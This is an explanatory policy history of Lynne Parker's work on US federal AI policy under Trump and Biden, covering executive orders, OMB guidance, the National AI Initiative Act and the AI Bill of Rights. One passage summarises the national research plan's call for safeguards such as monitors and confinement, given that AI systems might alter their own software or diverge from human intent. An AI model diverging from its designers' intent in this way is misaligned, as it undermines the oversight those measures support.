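# Lynne Parker and US federal AI policy under Trump and Biden, 2018–2022

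## Parker's work in the Trump White House, 2018 to 2020

Lynne Parker is an American roboticist from the University of Tennessee who worked on artificial intelligence (AI) policy in the White House from August 2018 to August 2022, first under Donald Trump and then under Joe Biden. On 12 January 2021, eight days before Biden took office, she became founding director of the National AI Initiative Office, a coordinating office that Congress had just required by law, and she kept the post under Biden. Officials who shape policy seldom stay when the presidency changes party, so her four years there raise the question of which parts of federal AI policy continued because Congress had made them law and which continued because she stayed.

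### The office and the force of its documents

Parker worked in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), OSTP's job is to advise the president on science and technology, ensure that policy is based on sound science, and coordinate the scientific work of federal agencies. OSTP does not regulate companies, and other agencies control the research funding. Its staff therefore work largely through documents that someone else signs, and how long their work lasts depends greatly on the kind of document.

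A law is the hardest to undo. Both houses of Congress must pass it, and it stays in force until Congress changes it. A new president can request less money for it or carry it out slowly, but cannot cancel it.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It rests on powers that the Constitution or existing laws give the president, and it cannot override a law or provide money that Congress has not granted. The next president can revoke it with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policies, now marks that order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

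Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ranks even lower. OMB prepares the president's budget and reviews agencies' draft regulations, so agencies have good reason to follow its memoranda. But a memorandum applies only to agencies, and a later OMB director can replace it without asking Congress.

Orders and memoranda remain in effect until someone withdraws them, so a new administration keeps its predecessor's by doing nothing. Congress can also draw on an order when it writes legislation. A later statute, reprinted by the legal reference site CustomsMobile, requires OMB to consider the principles of Executive Order 13960, one of Trump's AI orders, when it writes guidance on AI in government.

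### A specialist on loan

Parker researched how to get robots to work together. Her 1994 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described ALLIANCE, a design for cooperation among several robots. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Lynne Parker Biography* calls it the first thesis anywhere on multi-robot systems. WNKY's *Biden’s AI czar focuses on societal risks, preventing harm* lists cleaning up after a nuclear disaster and pulling barnacles off ships among the intended uses. She spent several years at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and joined the University of Tennessee faculty in 2002.

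Parker first worked in federal policy under Barack Obama. In 2015 and 2016 she ran the division of information and intelligent systems at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research at American universities. In June 2016 a government subcommittee on AI asked for a national research plan. Parker co-chaired the task force that wrote it with Jason Matheny, then head of the intelligence agencies' advanced research arm. Its members came from agencies including NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Security Agency.

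The plan appeared that October. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the task force had to say where such money should go, with particular attention to work that industry was unlikely to pay for. It settled on seven strategies:

- long-term research
- collaboration between people and AI systems
- the ethical, legal and social effects of AI
- safety and security
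- shared data for training and testing
- standards and benchmarks
- the supply of trained researchers

Parker went back to Tennessee, where she served as interim dean of engineering. She joined OSTP in the Trump White House as assistant director for artificial intelligence in August 2018 (the date is from Reilly's 2021 article *White House A.I. director says U.S. should model Europe’s approach*). She came on detail, meaning the university lent her to the government while she kept her professorship. She had already done much the same work for a Democratic president.

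The office had few senior officials when Parker joined. According to Physics World, Michael Kratsios, Trump's senior technology official, was in effect also the president's science adviser until the meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier took that job in January 2019. In November 2019 Kratsios, by then US chief technology officer, promoted Parker to deputy chief technology officer. Nextgov's *White House Builds Out Science and Tech Office* (2019) contrasted her promotion with the administration's slowness in filling technology posts. "Federal AI coordinator" fairly describes her work in these years, but it was never her title.

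### The American AI Initiative

On 11 February 2019 Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative, his administration's AI strategy. According to a speaker biography for the 2019 supercomputing conference SC19, Parker helped lead the order's development. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so this is probably her own account, though it fits her position. The order also drew on what more than 100 officials, academics and executives said at a White House summit on AI and industry in May 2018, before her appointment.

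The fullest statement of how Parker herself presented the strategy is a set of slides from June 2019, Parker, in *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative*. She divided it into seven lines of work, each with a "key message":

1. Research funding. Agencies were to treat AI as a priority in their research budgets. The order attached no new money.
2. Infrastructure. Agencies with supercomputers, among them the Department of Energy and NASA, were to favour AI projects when they shared out computing time, and all agencies were to open more of their data to researchers.
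3. Regulation. OMB was to write guidance for agencies that regulate uses of AI.
4. Workforce. Agencies were to steer existing fellowships and training programmes towards AI.
5. Defence. The military was to adopt AI faster, and use it responsibly.
6. Government services. Agencies were to use AI to serve the public better.
7. International work. The United States was to cooperate with like-minded countries.

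Her message on regulation was that government regulations "must support innovation while maintaining civil liberties, privacy, and American values." The examples on the slides all showed regulators accommodating a technology: a trial programme for drones, a federal policy on automated vehicles, and the Food and Drug Administration's April 2018 decision to permit an AI-based medical tool.

The White House later gave a different list in its own summary of the initiative, with five lines of effort: research investment, computing and data, technical standards, workforce, and work with allies. It added that the National AI Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021, wrote all five into statute. The list omits regulation, defence and government services. OMB and the president issued detailed rules for two of these, the regulation of private AI and the government's own use of it, in the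 last weeks of 2020, in documents that Biden could have withdrawn.

### The research plan and the OECD principles

Parker's other large task was to revise the 2016 plan she had helped write. In August 2018, the month she arrived, the administration told its Select Committee on AI, a group of senior officials from the agencies that do most federal AI research, to update the plan. Parker oversaw the work across agencies. The committee asked for public comments and received nearly 50. No commenter asked it to drop any of the plan's seven strategies.

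The National Science and Technology Council published the result, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, in June 2019. It reprints the Obama-era text almost unchanged and puts new material in shaded boxes at the start of each strategy. The eighth strategy, the only new one, calls for more partnerships between government, universities and companies, because many replies had pointed to the fast growth of private AI research. The update deals only with research and makes no recommendations on regulation.

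One surviving passage covers "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". It raises the possibility that AI systems will one day substantially change their own software. It calls for research into safeguards, including monitors that check whether a system still behaves as its designers intended, ways to confine a system during evaluation, and methods for a system to infer what its users value. The 2019 additions go a little further, calling for safety methods that keep pace with the capability of AI systems.

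No law required Trump's officials to keep any of the plan's strategies. The plan is an early example of AI policy carrying over from one party's administration to the other's without action by Congress. Parker had a leading part in both versions, but her involvement is unlikely to be the only reason the strategies survived. Agencies and outside researchers also wanted to keep them, and a new administration has little reason to object to a list of research topics.

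Abroad, the main product of the period was a set of AI principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich democracies. An expert group drafted them between September 2018 and February 2019, and 42 countries, six of them from outside the organisation, backed them on 22 May 2019. Five principles describe trustworthy AI:

- inclusive growth and well-being
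- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Five more recommendations concern national policy, such as investing in research and preparing for changes in the labour market. None of this is legally binding on governments. Parker nevertheless called it a "historic" consensus in her slides, and the administration, though wary of regulation at home, had endorsed fairness and accountability as goals.

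### Guidance on regulating private AI

The February 2019 order required OMB to advise agencies on regulating AI, in coordination with the director of OSTP and two other White House offices. Parker's slides listed a draft for public comment as due around June 2019, but it came out seven months late, in January 2020. Parker helped present it. She told reporters on a call that the Department of Transportation would draw on the draft's principles when considering rules for AI-powered drones, and the Food and Drug Administration when reviewing medical devices, according to Axios' *White House pushes light-touch regulation for AI* (2020).

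That same week, Parker made her best-known remark on regulation. After describing the principles as "intentionally high-level", she said, "We purposely wanted to avoid top-down, one-size-fits-all, blanket regulations." Matt O'Brien reported the remark for the Associated Press in *White House proposes guidelines for regulating the use of AI* (2020), published by Inquirer Technology. She was discussing the draft, ten months before the final text, and defending the choice to leave the details to each regulator, which is not quite the same as opposing regulation. (In 2021, under Biden, she spoke well of Europe's approach.) In the same report, Terah Lyons of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit backed by large technology firms, welcomed the attention to fairness but saw no clear mechanism for holding AI systems accountable.

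OMB issued the final version on 17 November 2020, two weeks after Trump lost the election. OMB's director, Russell Vought, signed the memorandum, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020). It is addressed to the heads of all executive departments and agencies, including independent regulators, over which the White House had less control. It covers AI that private parties develop and use, but not the government's own AI, and it imposed no new duties on companies.

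What regulators got was a way of deciding. An agency should first ask whether federal regulation is necessary at all, or whether existing rules, a pilot programme or a voluntary standard would do. If it does consider a new rule, it should weigh ten principles:

- public trust
- public participation
- scientific integrity
- risk assessment
- benefits and costs
- flexibility
- fairness and non-discrimination
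- disclosure and transparency
- safety and security
- coordination between agencies

Throughout, the memorandum compares an AI system with what would happen without it. For instance, a diagnostic program's mistakes would have to be judged against those doctors already make. If an application lowers a risk that would otherwise exist, the memorandum presumes that regulation should permit it.

The memorandum's firmest language warns against overreach. Agencies "must avoid" steps that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth", and must not hold AI to "an impossibly high standard". The guidance on discrimination, disclosure and safety usually uses "should" instead. The memorandum also suggests that agencies may use their powers against burdensome or conflicting state laws. But a technical appendix acknowledges that an AI system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original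 human intent", and recommends closer attention to applications where failure would do more harm.

The Brookings commentary *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* credited the memorandum with a nuanced understanding of AI but saw "real causes for concern" about its long-term effect on regulation. That effect would depend on the next administration, because agencies with regulatory powers had until 17 May 2021, nearly four months into the next presidency, to send OMB their plans for following the guidance. The law firm Wiley's *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition* noted at the time that the planning would fall to new leadership.

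### Executive Order 13960

The government's own use of AI got separate treatment. Parker had led a panel on the subject at a White House summit in September 2019, where agencies compared their early projects. On 3 December 2020 Trump signed Executive Order 13960, whose text is in the Federal Register (2020), the government's official journal. It sets nine principles for civilian agencies. Their AI must be:

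- lawful and respectful of the nation's values
- purposeful, with benefits that significantly outweigh the risks
- accurate, reliable and effective
- safe, secure and resilient
- understandable to experts and users
- responsible and traceable, with clear human roles
- regularly monitored
- transparent
- accountable

The order's principles are worded more strictly than the advice to regulators two weeks earlier. Agencies "shall adhere" to them, and the order calls for a way to switch off systems that violate them.

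The order also required each agency to inventory its current and planned uses of AI every year. A council of the agencies' chief information officers had 60 days to set a format, and each agency then had 180 days to complete its first inventory. The agency had a further 120 days to publish as much of the inventory as privacy and security allowed, and to plan how to correct or retire any system that did not meet the principles. Before this order, the government had no general requirement of this kind, and outsiders had no single place to find out which agencies used AI and for what.

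The order has wide exemptions, which cover the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, national security systems, research projects, and AI inside commercial products such as word processors. It gives citizens no right to sue an agency that ignores it, and carrying it out is subject to available funds. OMB had 180 days to publish a plan for further guidance. The first inventories were due in the middle of 2021 and their publication near the end of that year, so nearly all the work fell to agencies under Biden. Some of it was still unfinished when Parker left.

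## The 2021 transition and what carried over

### Three weeks in January

The National AI Initiative Act became law as a small part of the annual defence bill. According to MeriTalk, it had not passed Congress on its own. Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, the leading Democrat and Republican on the House science committee, welcomed its inclusion in a joint statement. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. Both houses overrode him, and the bill became law with the Senate's vote on 1 January 2021.

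OSTP opened the National AI Initiative Office on 12 January, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *White House launches the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office* (2021). FedScoop's *National AI Initiative Office launched by White House* reports that Parker became the office's founding director and remained deputy chief technology officer. She kept both posts after Biden took office on 20 January, and a May 2022 government report still lists her under both titles (NAIRR Task Force, 2022).

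Trump's officials made Parker director eight days before Biden took office, and Biden's officials kept her in the job. FedScoop named her as founding director at the launch, and the Associated Press reported, in a story on WNKY's site, that she took the role "in the waning days of the Trump administration". Reilly, writing in Fortune in November 2021, said she was "promoted" to the directorship under Biden, an understandable mistake, since she did nearly all of her work as director under him.

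The outgoing White House presented the Act as confirmation of Trump's own programme. In announcing the new office, it listed the policies that Congress had "codified into law", including the research institutes, regular updates to the national research plan and a yearly total of federal spending on AI research. It also credited the Act with expanding two of Trump's policies, by adding a framework for assessing AI risks to the work on technical standards and a plan for a National AI Research Resource to the effort to open government computers and data to researchers. It cited "strong bipartisan support for the Administration's longstanding effort" but did not mention the veto. The list is still a useful guide to the origins of the inherited programmes.

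### What the Act requires of the office

The Act's text is in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020). It tells the director of OSTP to set up the office, appoint its director and give it enough staff, who may include people borrowed from other agencies. The office's director has four duties:

- to give technical and administrative support to two committees, one of officials from across the government and one of outside advisers
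- to act as the point of contact on federal AI activities for agencies, companies, universities, state governments and others
- to hold regular public outreach, including with civil rights and disability rights organisations
- to help agencies across the government use the technology and expertise that the initiative produces

These are modest powers. The director cannot give orders to agencies, write rules for companies or award research grants. The Trump White House had described the job as "overseeing and implementing" the national AI strategy, but the Act gives the coordinating role to the committee of officials, so Parker's office was closer to a secretariat. The OSTP director co-chairs the committee with a representative of the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) or the Department of Energy, who changes each year. The initiative expires at the start of 2031, ten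 years after the Act became law, unless Congress extends it.

The Act protects the office much better than it protects the director. Biden's officials could not have closed the office unless Congress changed the law, but they could have replaced Parker at any time, because the Act gives the director no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. The head of OSTP alone appoints the director, without a Senate vote. Kelvin Droegemeier held that position on 12 January, so he formally appointed Parker, and his successors were free to appoint someone else.

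### How Parker could stay

Parker's employment status made it easier for her to stay. Political appointees normally resign when the presidency changes hands, but Parker was still on loan from her university under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies exchange staff with universities and state and local governments. An OSTP spokesperson confirmed the arrangement in FedScoop's *White House Deputy CTO and National AI Director Lynne Parker* when she left.

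Under the U.S. Code's *General provisions* on these assignments, such a loan may last up to two years, and the head of the agency may extend it by up to two more. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) bars an agency from taking someone who has already spent four continuous years on loan, unless that person first returns to their home institution for at least 12 months.

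Parker arrived in August 2018, so a first term of two years would have ended in August 2020, while Trump was president. If OSTP then gave her the full extension, her loan already ran to August 2022 when Biden took office, and keeping her would have required no new appointment or agreement. If the first extension was shorter, someone in the Biden White House must have renewed it. Either way, the law did not allow the loan to run past August 2022.

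OSTP or the university could end the loan at any time, and the regulations call only for 30 days' notice "where possible" and a statement of reasons. No outside body had to approve her staying, because the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, leaves such agreements to the agency and the lending institution, according to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. The same guidance allows people on loan to lead projects and assign work. They may not carry out federal employees' annual performance reviews or discipline them, but these limits matter little in a job that consists mostly of coordinating other agencies.

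There were also political reasons for continuity. Both administrations had promised to fund more AI research, set new technical standards and help guide regulation, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic. Parker had also worked on AI research policy under Obama, so Biden's team had little reason to see her as a Trump loyalist.

OSTP also had no permanent director in the first months who might have replaced her. Kei Koizumi ran the office as acting director until the Senate confirmed the geneticist Eric Lander on 28 May 2021, according to the White House's list of science announcements. An acting director could have appointed someone else, but would have had less reason to reshuffle the staff just before a new director arrived. It is not publicly known who decided to keep Parker, or whether her loan was simply allowed to continue.

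### The first months under Biden

The National AI Initiative Office was quiet at first. Its first prominent product under Biden was a new version of AI.gov, which OSTP launched on 5 May 2021 to collect the government's AI strategies, reports and agency news. Parker said in the White House's announcement that the site "provides visibility into the coordinated work across the federal government".

The announcement listed three aims for the initiative, all of which are in the Act: leadership in AI research, the development and use of trustworthy AI, and a workforce prepared for AI. The site's tone differed noticeably from the Trump White House's, but its description of the office's purpose came from Congress.

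### Five inherited programmes

Five programmes account for most of what Parker's office was coordinating or supporting by the time she left.

| Programme | Origin | State in August 2022 | What kept it going |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource task force | The 2020 Act | Interim report out, final report due in November | Law, though OSTP chose Parker as co-chair |
| National AI Research Institutes | NSF programme launched in October 2019 | 18 institutes, $360 million | Agencies' choice at first, then law, with money from Congress |
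| AI Risk Management Framework | Trump's 2019 order on standards, expanded by the Act | Unfinished | Law |
| National AI Advisory Committee | The 2020 Act | Members appointed, no report yet | Law |
| National AI research plan | Obama's 2016 plan, updated under Trump in 2019 | Next update due at the end of 2022 | Choice until 2021, then law |

By 2021 all five had a basis in statute, so none depended on an executive order. Biden also left Trump's AI orders, including Executive Order 13960, in force. Of the five, Parker was most directly involved in the task force and the research plan. NSF ran the institutes, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the risk framework, and the Commerce Department appointed the advisers.

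### The research resource task force

Much AI research requires computing power and data that only large companies and the richest universities can afford. In the Act, Congress asked for a task force to study whether and how the government should build a shared facility for other researchers. The law required 12 members, all technical experts, with four each from government, universities and private organisations. The directors of OSTP and NSF were to lead it or send someone in their place, and Parker took OSTP's seat.

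The task force's members were due to be appointed within 120 days, by 1 May 2021. OSTP and NSF announced them on 10 June, about a week after Lander started work, in the White House's *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021). They included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Moore of Google and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI. At the first meeting, on 28 July, Parker explained what Congress had asked for, according to the White House's *Readout of the First National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Meeting* (2021). NSF changed its co-chair that October, while Parker remained co-chair until she left OSTP.

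The task force held seven public meetings, heard from 39 experts and considered 84 written responses from the public before it issued its interim report on 25 May 2022. The report recommended linking existing and new facilities instead of building one giant computer centre. Researchers and students would use a single online portal to reach government supercomputers, commercial cloud services, datasets and places to test AI systems. Several federal agencies would pay for the system, and an independent organisation outside government would run it, under a board of governors.

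Some computing time would be free and some would carry a fee. Researchers would compete for the scarcest resources, and the managers would weigh the merit of the research and the aim of broadening participation. The task force also wanted ethics training for every user, an ethics review of the research, and resources set aside for work on trustworthy AI. Parker told reporters that the resource was "intended for the research community, primarily academia", though small companies with certain federal research grants might also use it. FedScoop reported her remarks in *Task force shares its preliminary vision for a National AI Research Resource*.

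Congress had already decided much of this agenda. The Act lists nine subjects that the plan had to cover, including security, government data, privacy and civil rights. It let the task force choose the facility's goals, and one of the four the task force chose, increasing the diversity of AI researchers, is not among the nine subjects. Parker (2022), in *Bridging the Resource Divide for Artificial Intelligence Research*, defended this goal on practical grounds, arguing that when few people have access to the tools, a narrow range of ideas goes into AI systems and the results can perpetuate bias. A task force under Trump would have had to meet the same legal requirements but might well have chosen different goals.

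The Act required the task force to recommend a plan for the resource but gave it no authority to build it, which would take money and another decision. The final report was due within six months of the task force's first report, but came out on 24 January 2023, after Parker had left (White House, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report*, 2023). Under the Act, the task force dissolved 90 days after the final report.

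### The research institutes

The institutes are groups of universities, each working on one area of AI with partners from industry and government. Gibson, in *New NSF AI Research Institutes to push forward the frontiers*, dates the programme to October 2019, more than a year before the Act. NSF and the Department of Agriculture announced the first seven institutes, each with about $20 million, on 26 August 2020. Their subjects included weather forecasting, classroom teaching, discovering new molecules and farming.

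NSF was already planning the next round that August, with an expected $160 million for about eight more institutes. On 29 July 2021, under Biden, it announced 11, for a combined $220 million. Google, Amazon, Intel and Accenture helped pay for some of them. The first round had cost $140 million, according to *Expanding the geography of innovation* (Bates, 2021), so the two rounds totaled $360 million. The institutes' work now reached 40 states and the District of Columbia.

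The second round was therefore larger than planned, but Biden's officials did not start it, and it was under way before Congress passed the Act. The Act made the NSF programme a legal duty, but only "subject to the availability of funds", so Congress can still withhold its funding in any year's budget. Awards already made are more secure because each runs for five years, so the first seven institutes could expect support until 2025, beyond the end of Biden's term.

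Parker promoted the institutes, but she did not award these grants, and her office had no power to. As she left, she told Federal News Network that the institutes were good for American competitiveness because they brought together experts and students from many disciplines.

### The risk framework and the advisory committee

The AI Risk Management Framework grew out of an uncontroversial part of Trump's strategy. In his February 2019 order, Trump asked for federal work on technical standards for AI, such as agreed ways of measuring whether a system is accurate or reliable. Congress went further in the *National AI Initiative Act* (2020), giving NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI systems. NIST has no power to regulate companies.

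NIST was still working on its AI Risk Management Framework when Parker left, and published it in January 2023. The work continued under Biden because Congress had specified the agency, the product and the deadline in law. It would have gone ahead whoever ran the National AI Initiative Office. Biden's officials could influence the framework's contents and decide how prominently to promote it.

The National AI Advisory Committee moved more slowly. The Act required the commerce secretary to appoint outside experts to advise the president and Parker's office on subjects including American competitiveness, the effect of AI on jobs, legal accountability and progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI with human-like breadth of ability). A subcommittee would advise on police use of AI, including facial recognition.

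In June 2021 the White House promised the committee "in the coming weeks". The Department of Commerce set it up that September, working with Parker's office, and began looking for members. In November Parker said at a Fortune conference that her office was still forming it. The Act required the committee's first report by 1 January 2022, less than two months later. The department appointed the first members in April 2022, and they had not reported by the time Parker left. The Act made the committee compulsory but set no penalty for delay, and the committee, like the task force, started late.

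### The next research plan

Officials had chosen to write the 2016 plan and its 2019 update, but the Act required the committee of officials to produce a strategic plan for AI by 1 January 2023 and to update it at least every three years after that.

The law also specified more of the new plan's contents. The plan had to set goals, priorities and measures of progress, and explain how agencies would support long-term research, provide data and computing power, train workers, and study the ethical, safety and environmental questions that AI raises. The 2016 strategies already covered most of these subjects, but the law made them harder for a future administration to drop.

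As she left, Parker said the update, the third version, would appear at the end of 2022, so her successor would have to finish it. She told Federal News Network that the 2019 version had "kicked off a lot of federal and national activity in AI".

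## How Biden's priorities differed, and the AI Bill of Rights

### New priorities in 2021

The Associated Press interviewed Parker in early June 2021, the week Eric Lander took charge of OSTP. Its reporter wrote that one of her first tasks was to adapt to Biden's priorities. These included confronting AI's risks to society and applying AI to causes such as climate change and health equity (narrowing health gaps between social groups). Parker spoke mainly about bias. She said responsible use of AI meant that "we're not disadvantaging certain people".

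Bias was already a familiar subject to Parker. In its November 2020 guidance, OMB had told regulators to consider discrimination, but as one of ten principles, and had reminded them that AI might also reduce it. For *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Hendrix (2022) interviewed Alex Engler, who studied algorithms and policy at the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Engler credited Trump's officials with a great deal of work on AI, but said they had never set out broadly how algorithms could harm civil liberties or what the government should do about it.

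Ryan Calo, co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press that he saw the change in the new AI.gov website. It presented AI "as a global project, improving humanity", he said, whereas Trump's officials had talked of "a race that we have to win". The Trump White House's version of the site supports his point about tone. Its four themes were American innovation, American industry, the American worker and American values, and it quoted Trump on why leadership in AI mattered to economic and national security.

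Biden's officials still wanted the US to compete, so Calo's contrast goes too far if it suggests otherwise. In the White House's *The Biden Administration Launches AI.gov Aimed at Broadening Access* (2021), OSTP's acting director, Kei Koizumi, argued that wider access to AI would help American competitiveness. The headings on AI.gov also closely resemble those in Parker's slides from two years earlier.

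| Parker's slides, June 2019 | Nearest priority on AI.gov, May 2021 |
|---|---|
| Research funding | Innovation |
| Infrastructure | Infrastructure |
| Regulation | Advancing trustworthy AI |
| Workforce | Education and training |
| Defence | No separate heading |
| Government services | Applications |
| International work | International cooperation |

The clearest change is in the third row, where the heading shifted from regulating without slowing innovation in 2019 to making AI trustworthy in 2021. Even so, according to the privacy group EPIC's notice *White House Launches Website for National AI Initiative, AI.gov* (2021), the new site embraced the OECD's AI principles, which Trump's administration had backed in 2019. The six headings leave out health equity and climate change, so the list understates how far the priorities had moved.

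Biden's new priorities were clear at the White House well before they reached most agencies. On his first day in office, he ordered agencies to address racial inequity in their work, and they had a year to produce plans. Harlan Yu, who runs Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and justice, read the plans and said that very few dealt with technology at all. He was speaking at an event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022).

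Parker's message on China hardly changed. Both administrations cited its mass surveillance and its scoring of citizens' behaviour as uses of AI that democracies should avoid. In November 2021 she also described China as a competitor with an advantage because it holds so much data. Reilly reported that she wanted democracies to work together on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let researchers learn from personal data without exposing the people it describes. She said this would make democracies "better able to compete" with countries that had no such privacy limits.

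Calo guessed that Parker fitted in better under Biden because she believed in expertise. Parker herself does not compare the two presidents in the interview.

### Parker's statements on regulation

In January 2020 Parker defended the Trump administration's wish to avoid "one-size-fits-all" rules. In June 2021 she told the Associated Press that she was looking closely at Europe's attempt to limit risky uses of AI.

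The European Commission had proposed its AI Act that April, sorting uses of AI by risk. The act would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. Uses that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit, would require testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Chatbots and some other systems would only have to be identified as AI, and most remaining uses would face no new requirements.

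Parker went further at a Fortune conference in Boston in November 2021. The interviewer asked whether the United States needed a vision for AI regulation like the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. She replied that "just a patchwork of regulatory approaches" was "not helping innovation at all". She argued that the right regulation could encourage innovation, because people will not use technology they do not trust. She called the AI Act "a very good comprehensive approach that the U.S. should consider".

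In her quoted words, Parker committed only to considering Europe's approach. The headline on Reilly's report went further, saying that the United States "should model" that approach, and his article described a European-style vision as "a must" for her. ASME's *Director of the National AI Initiative Office Shares the Administration's AI Priorities*, an engineering society's account of the same talk, also describes her explaining how the country could follow the EU.

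She also said that how much explanation users of an AI system get should depend on what is at stake. Doctors prescribe some drugs because they work, without fully knowing how. Similarly, if an AI system works and doesn't threaten anyone's life or civil rights, its users might not need a detailed explanation of its reasoning. She noted that developers often had to choose between making a system more accurate and making it easier to understand, and hoped that research would make that choice unnecessary.

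Parker returned to the subject at a Nextgov event on 6 October 2022, after leaving the White House. She rejected "an overarching approach that tries to treat all AI the same" because, she said, the uses of AI differ too much, Jose Rascon reported for MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. She wanted each regulatory agency to look at the uses of AI in its own field and work out what rules those uses needed.

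Her praise for a single comprehensive law conflicts somewhat with her later preference for rules by sector, though the AI Act removes much of the conflict by grading its rules by risk. It sets very different requirements for a spam filter and a program that ranks job applicants, so someone could admire it for that reason and still think uniform rules would fail.

Grading AI systems by risk does not settle who should write the rules. The European approach uses one statute to set common requirements for high-risk systems in employment, credit and education. In 2022 Parker favoured having separate agencies use their existing powers, which are uneven. Engler told Hendrix that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, can act against an employer that uses a biased hiring program but not against the company that sells it. The Federal Trade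 Commission, however, can demand large amounts of data from the companies it oversees. Leaving AI to existing regulators could therefore produce the patchwork that Parker had warned about.

Engler still thought the sector approach was right. He gave the example of property valuation, where housing regulators were looking at bias in both human appraisers and software, and could deal with both at once. Sector regulators also do not need a general legal definition of AI. European lawmakers had yet to agree on one in October 2022, well over a year after the Commission's proposal.

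Parker's position probably changed less than the three quotations suggest. Her remarks of 2020 and 2022 are very similar, and in 2021 she was a serving official answering a question about Europe at a conference. She may also have meant a patchwork across countries, since she then said that democracies should regulate consistently with one another. That would be compatible with dividing regulation among American agencies. Her tone did change, from mostly warning against excessive regulation in 2020 to describing regulation as a source of trust by 2021.

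### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The Biden White House's main statement on the harms of AI came from another part of OSTP. On 8 October 2021 Lander and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who was OSTP's deputy director for science and society, published an article in Wired calling for a bill of rights for a world powered by AI. The name recalls the first ten amendments to the US Constitution, which courts can enforce, but OSTP had no power to create such rights.

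The drafting took a year. OSTP held six public panels with outside organisations, on subjects from health care to criminal justice. It received 130 responses to a request for information on biometric technologies, such as facial recognition, and about 300 people attended two listening sessions. Staff also met civil rights groups, high school activists, and companies including Google, Microsoft and Meta. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who worked on the document at OSTP from May 2021 to August 2022, told Hendrix that the team tried out its ideas on federal agencies as it wrote.

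OSTP published the result on 4 October 2022, less than two months after Parker's departure. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) sets out five principles:

- Safe and effective systems. Developers should test a system before release and monitor it afterwards, and should be prepared not to release it.
- Protection from algorithmic discrimination. Systems should not treat people worse, without justification, because of race, sex, disability or another characteristic that the law protects.
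- Data privacy. Systems should collect only the data they need, and people should have a say in how others use data about them.
- Notice and explanation. People should know when an automated system is in use and how it contributed to a decision about them.
- Human alternatives. People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can put mistakes right.

Most of the document's 73 pages are a technical companion. For each principle, it gives examples of harm, a list of practical steps, and cases where a government or company already does something similar. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist on the OSTP team, told the Brookings audience that engineers and policymakers could use the steps as a checklist.

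The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights deliberately leaves AI undefined. Its principles apply to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities, or access to essential services. They therefore cover a simple scoring formula that decides who gets a mortgage, but not a sophisticated program with no such effect. Venkatasubramanian explained that agencies and companies can stretch or shrink the term "AI" to suit themselves, so the team focused on who might be harmed.

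The Blueprint has no legal force. Its opening disclaimer calls it "non-binding" and says it "does not constitute U.S. government policy". Trump's Executive Order 13960, which bound civilian agencies, remained the stronger instrument for the government's own use of AI. The Blueprint cites that order as an example of good practice and declares its own principles consistent with it.

There is no public evidence that Parker helped write the Blueprint. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) announced it in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Nelson, Friedler, Venkatasubramanian and the lawyer Rashida Richardson represented OSTP at the public panels, and Parker did not. She was a senior official in the same small office, so she may well have commented on drafts. The document's visible link to her is through the work of her National AI Initiative Office. It cites that office's collection of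 agency AI inventories, and it describes the research institutes and the coming AI Risk Management Framework as ways to put its principles into practice.

### An example: screening tenants

Tenant-screening software illustrates how the Blueprint differed from the guidance OMB issued under Trump. Suppose a landlord buys a program that searches credit, eviction and criminal records and gives each applicant a score. One applicant gets a low score because of an eviction case that her previous landlord dropped. Eviction records are also more common among Black applicants in her city, so their scores are lower on average.

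The guidance that Vought signed applies to regulators, not to the landlord or the software company. The main regulator here is the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Fair Housing Act of 1968. HUD would first consider whether a new rule was necessary, given that the Act already bans racial discrimination in housing. It would compare the program with landlords who choose tenants by their own judgement, and if the program discriminated less, that would count in its favour. HUD could consider making landlords disclose that they use such software, but only after asking whether existing law was enough. It could also choose something milder than a rule, such as guidance or a pilot scheme. HUD could take all these steps, decide to do nothing, and still comply with the guidance Vought signed.

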